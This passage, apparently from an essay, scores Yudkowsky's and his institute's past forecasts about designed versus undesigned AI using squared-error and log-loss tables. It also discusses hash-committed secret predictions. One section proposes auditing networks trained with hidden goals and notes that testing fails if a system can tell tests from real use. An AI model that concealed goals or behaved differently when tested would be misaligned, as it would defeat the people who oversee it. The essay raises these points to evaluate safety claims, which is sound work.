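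Yudkowsky never gave a probability for the forecast, so we can't score it exactly. He has since called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity" because he expects any figures he states to be worse than his intuitions. The following numbers therefore only illustrate how much the score depends on the reading.

Let *p* be the probability that someone gives to designed AI coming first. If an undesigned AI comes first, the *squared error* is *p*² and the *log loss* is −ln(1 − *p*), which is the surprise measure used earlier. If designed AI comes first, the squared error is (1 − *p*)² and the log loss is −ln *p*. Lower scores are better.

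| Chance given to designed AI | Squared error if an undesigned AI is first | Log loss if an undesigned AI is first | Squared error if a designed AI is first | Log loss if a designed AI is first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.64 | 1.61 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 1.20 |

Somebody who knows nothing and gives designed AI a 50 per cent chance of coming first gets a squared error of 0.25 either way. If an undesigned AI comes first, a forecast of 80 per cent gets 0.64 and a forecast of 30 per cent gets 0.09. That outcome would therefore count heavily against the Institute if it is read as predicting that designed AI would come first, and modestly in its favour if it is read as saying only that safe AI must be designed.

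The texts give some support to each figure. In 2011 Yudkowsky told his audience how he expected AI to begin, and a reader could take this as an 80 per cent chance that it would be built from insights into intelligence. The phrase "We tend to visualize" suggests a figure nearer 50. If "designed" also means that the makers understand the result, 30 per cent or less may be closer to his view in 2008, since he seems to have thought that people would fully understand an AI only if they made a special effort.

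We can give a provisional score without waiting for the outcome. Suppose there is now a 95 per cent chance that the first general AI will be an undesigned one. The expected squared error is then about 0.61 for the author who gave designed AI an 80 per cent chance of coming first (0.95 × 0.64 + 0.05 × 0.04) and 0.11 for the one who gave it 30 per cent (0.95 × 0.09 + 0.05 × 0.49). These scores depend far less on whether general AI has already arrived, which is unresolved, than on the choice of reading.

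A single event is also weak evidence about an author's judgement. Someone who gives a probability of 80 per cent expects to be wrong one time in five, so a bad score here could be bad luck. Garfinkel's longer list would be better evidence of overconfidence if he had not selected its entries.

### What could test the safety requirement

None of these scores applies to the safety requirement, which is not about what comes first.

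One way to test the requirement would be to train networks with hidden goals and ask a team that doesn't know the goals to find them by examining the networks' workings. If such teams kept succeeding as the networks became more capable, and also missed no goals that the makers hadn't planted, people would have grounds for trusting an opaque system after inspecting it, which would count against the requirement. If networks kept passing the best available inspections and then turned out to have dangerous goals, that would count in favour of the requirement.

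Ordinary testing would be much less informative. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, we can be about 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 3/*n*. To show that it fails less than once in a million uses, we would need about three million tests. Even this assumes that the tests resemble real use, which they won't if the system can distinguish tests from real use.

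One well-supported example of a powerful AI that is safe but was not designed would refute the claim that safe AI must be designed. Failed attempts to make undesigned AI safe make the claim more plausible but cannot prove it, since researchers might later find a method that works. Nobody has built a powerful AI by design, so we also do not know whether understanding every part would be enough to make it safe.

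### Whether silence should cost points

Some defenders suggest that Yudkowsky's public writing is incomplete evidence of what he expected. One LessWrong reader argued that even if Yudkowsky had foreseen the power of modern neural networks, he would probably have kept quiet to avoid encouraging people to build something so hard to make safe. The reader did not claim that Yudkowsky had foreseen it, and argued that he can't get credit for a secret prediction but perhaps shouldn't be marked down for failing to publish one.

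A critic answered that someone who wants to keep a dangerous method quiet can avoid the subject, but Yudkowsky had repeatedly written dismissively about neural networks. If he had secretly believed in them, he would have been misleading his readers.

The critic also proposed a way to keep a prediction secret and still get credit for it. A *hash* is a short string of characters calculated from a text. The same text always gives the same string, but nobody can practically recover the text from the string. In 2008 a forecaster could have published the hash of "large neural networks will produce general AI first" and revealed the sentence fifteen years later. Anyone could then have hashed the sentence and checked that the result matched.

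The forecaster should add random characters to the sentence before hashing it, so that readers can't uncover the prediction by hashing likely guesses until one matches. Readers should also insist on seeing the text behind every hash the forecaster has published. Otherwise the forecaster could publish hashes of ten contradictory predictions and reveal only the one that came true.

The critic then argued that the absence of a hash must count against Yudkowsky. If revealing one would raise our opinion of his foresight, having none to reveal must lower it, because our expectations must balance on average. The defender accepted this for an ideal reasoner but not for people with limited time. The defender thought a scoring system could take points from people who predicted wrongly without penalizing people who made no prediction.

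The critic's reasoning is correct, but the penalty may be tiny. Suppose we start with a 20 per cent chance that an author foresaw the success of neural networks, and that an author who foresaw it had a 10 per cent chance of publishing a hash. When no hash appears, the chance that he foresaw it falls only to about 18 per cent:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.18.

If most people with secret predictions, say 60 per cent, published hashes of them, the probability that he had a secret prediction would fall to about 9 per cent. But few people did so in 2008, so the lack of a hash from him is almost no evidence that he had none.

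His statements matter much more. He warned in the 2006 chapter that neural networks were growing in power, which he would be unlikely to do if he was trying to hide their potential. The institute did mean to keep its most important insights private, so a secret prediction is not absurd. But even under a scoring system that doesn't penalize silence, he would lose points for his 2008 claim that nobody would succeed in designing AI without being able to explain why it would work.

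### The four results

The results below are as of October 2026.

| Claim | Best text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast: the first general AI will be one that its programmers designed and understood | Yudkowsky's remarks at Jane Street in 2011 on how he expected AI to begin, together with his preference for hand-coding over emulation in 2008. These support "designed" better than "understood". | Open, because people disagree about whether a general AI exists. The evidence runs heavily against it, but he gave no probability, so there is no exact score. |
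| The safety requirement: only an AI designed to be understood can be made reliably safe | His post of 3 December 2008, in which strong insight is the only way he can see to make a Friendly AI, and the 2006 chapter on global risk | Untested. The success of neural networks counts neither for it nor against it. |
| The understanding claim: people who do not understand intelligence are unlikely to succeed in building it | His 2008 sentence about what anyone who succeeds in designing AI must be able to explain | The evidence is heavily against it, and by 2023 he no longer held it. In other texts from 2001 to 2008 he had allowed for exceptions. |
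| The plan: the institute will build a seed AI itself | *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) and the institute's 2006 appeal for funds | An intention, so neither true nor false. The institute did not build a seed AI, and the dates it hoped for have passed. |
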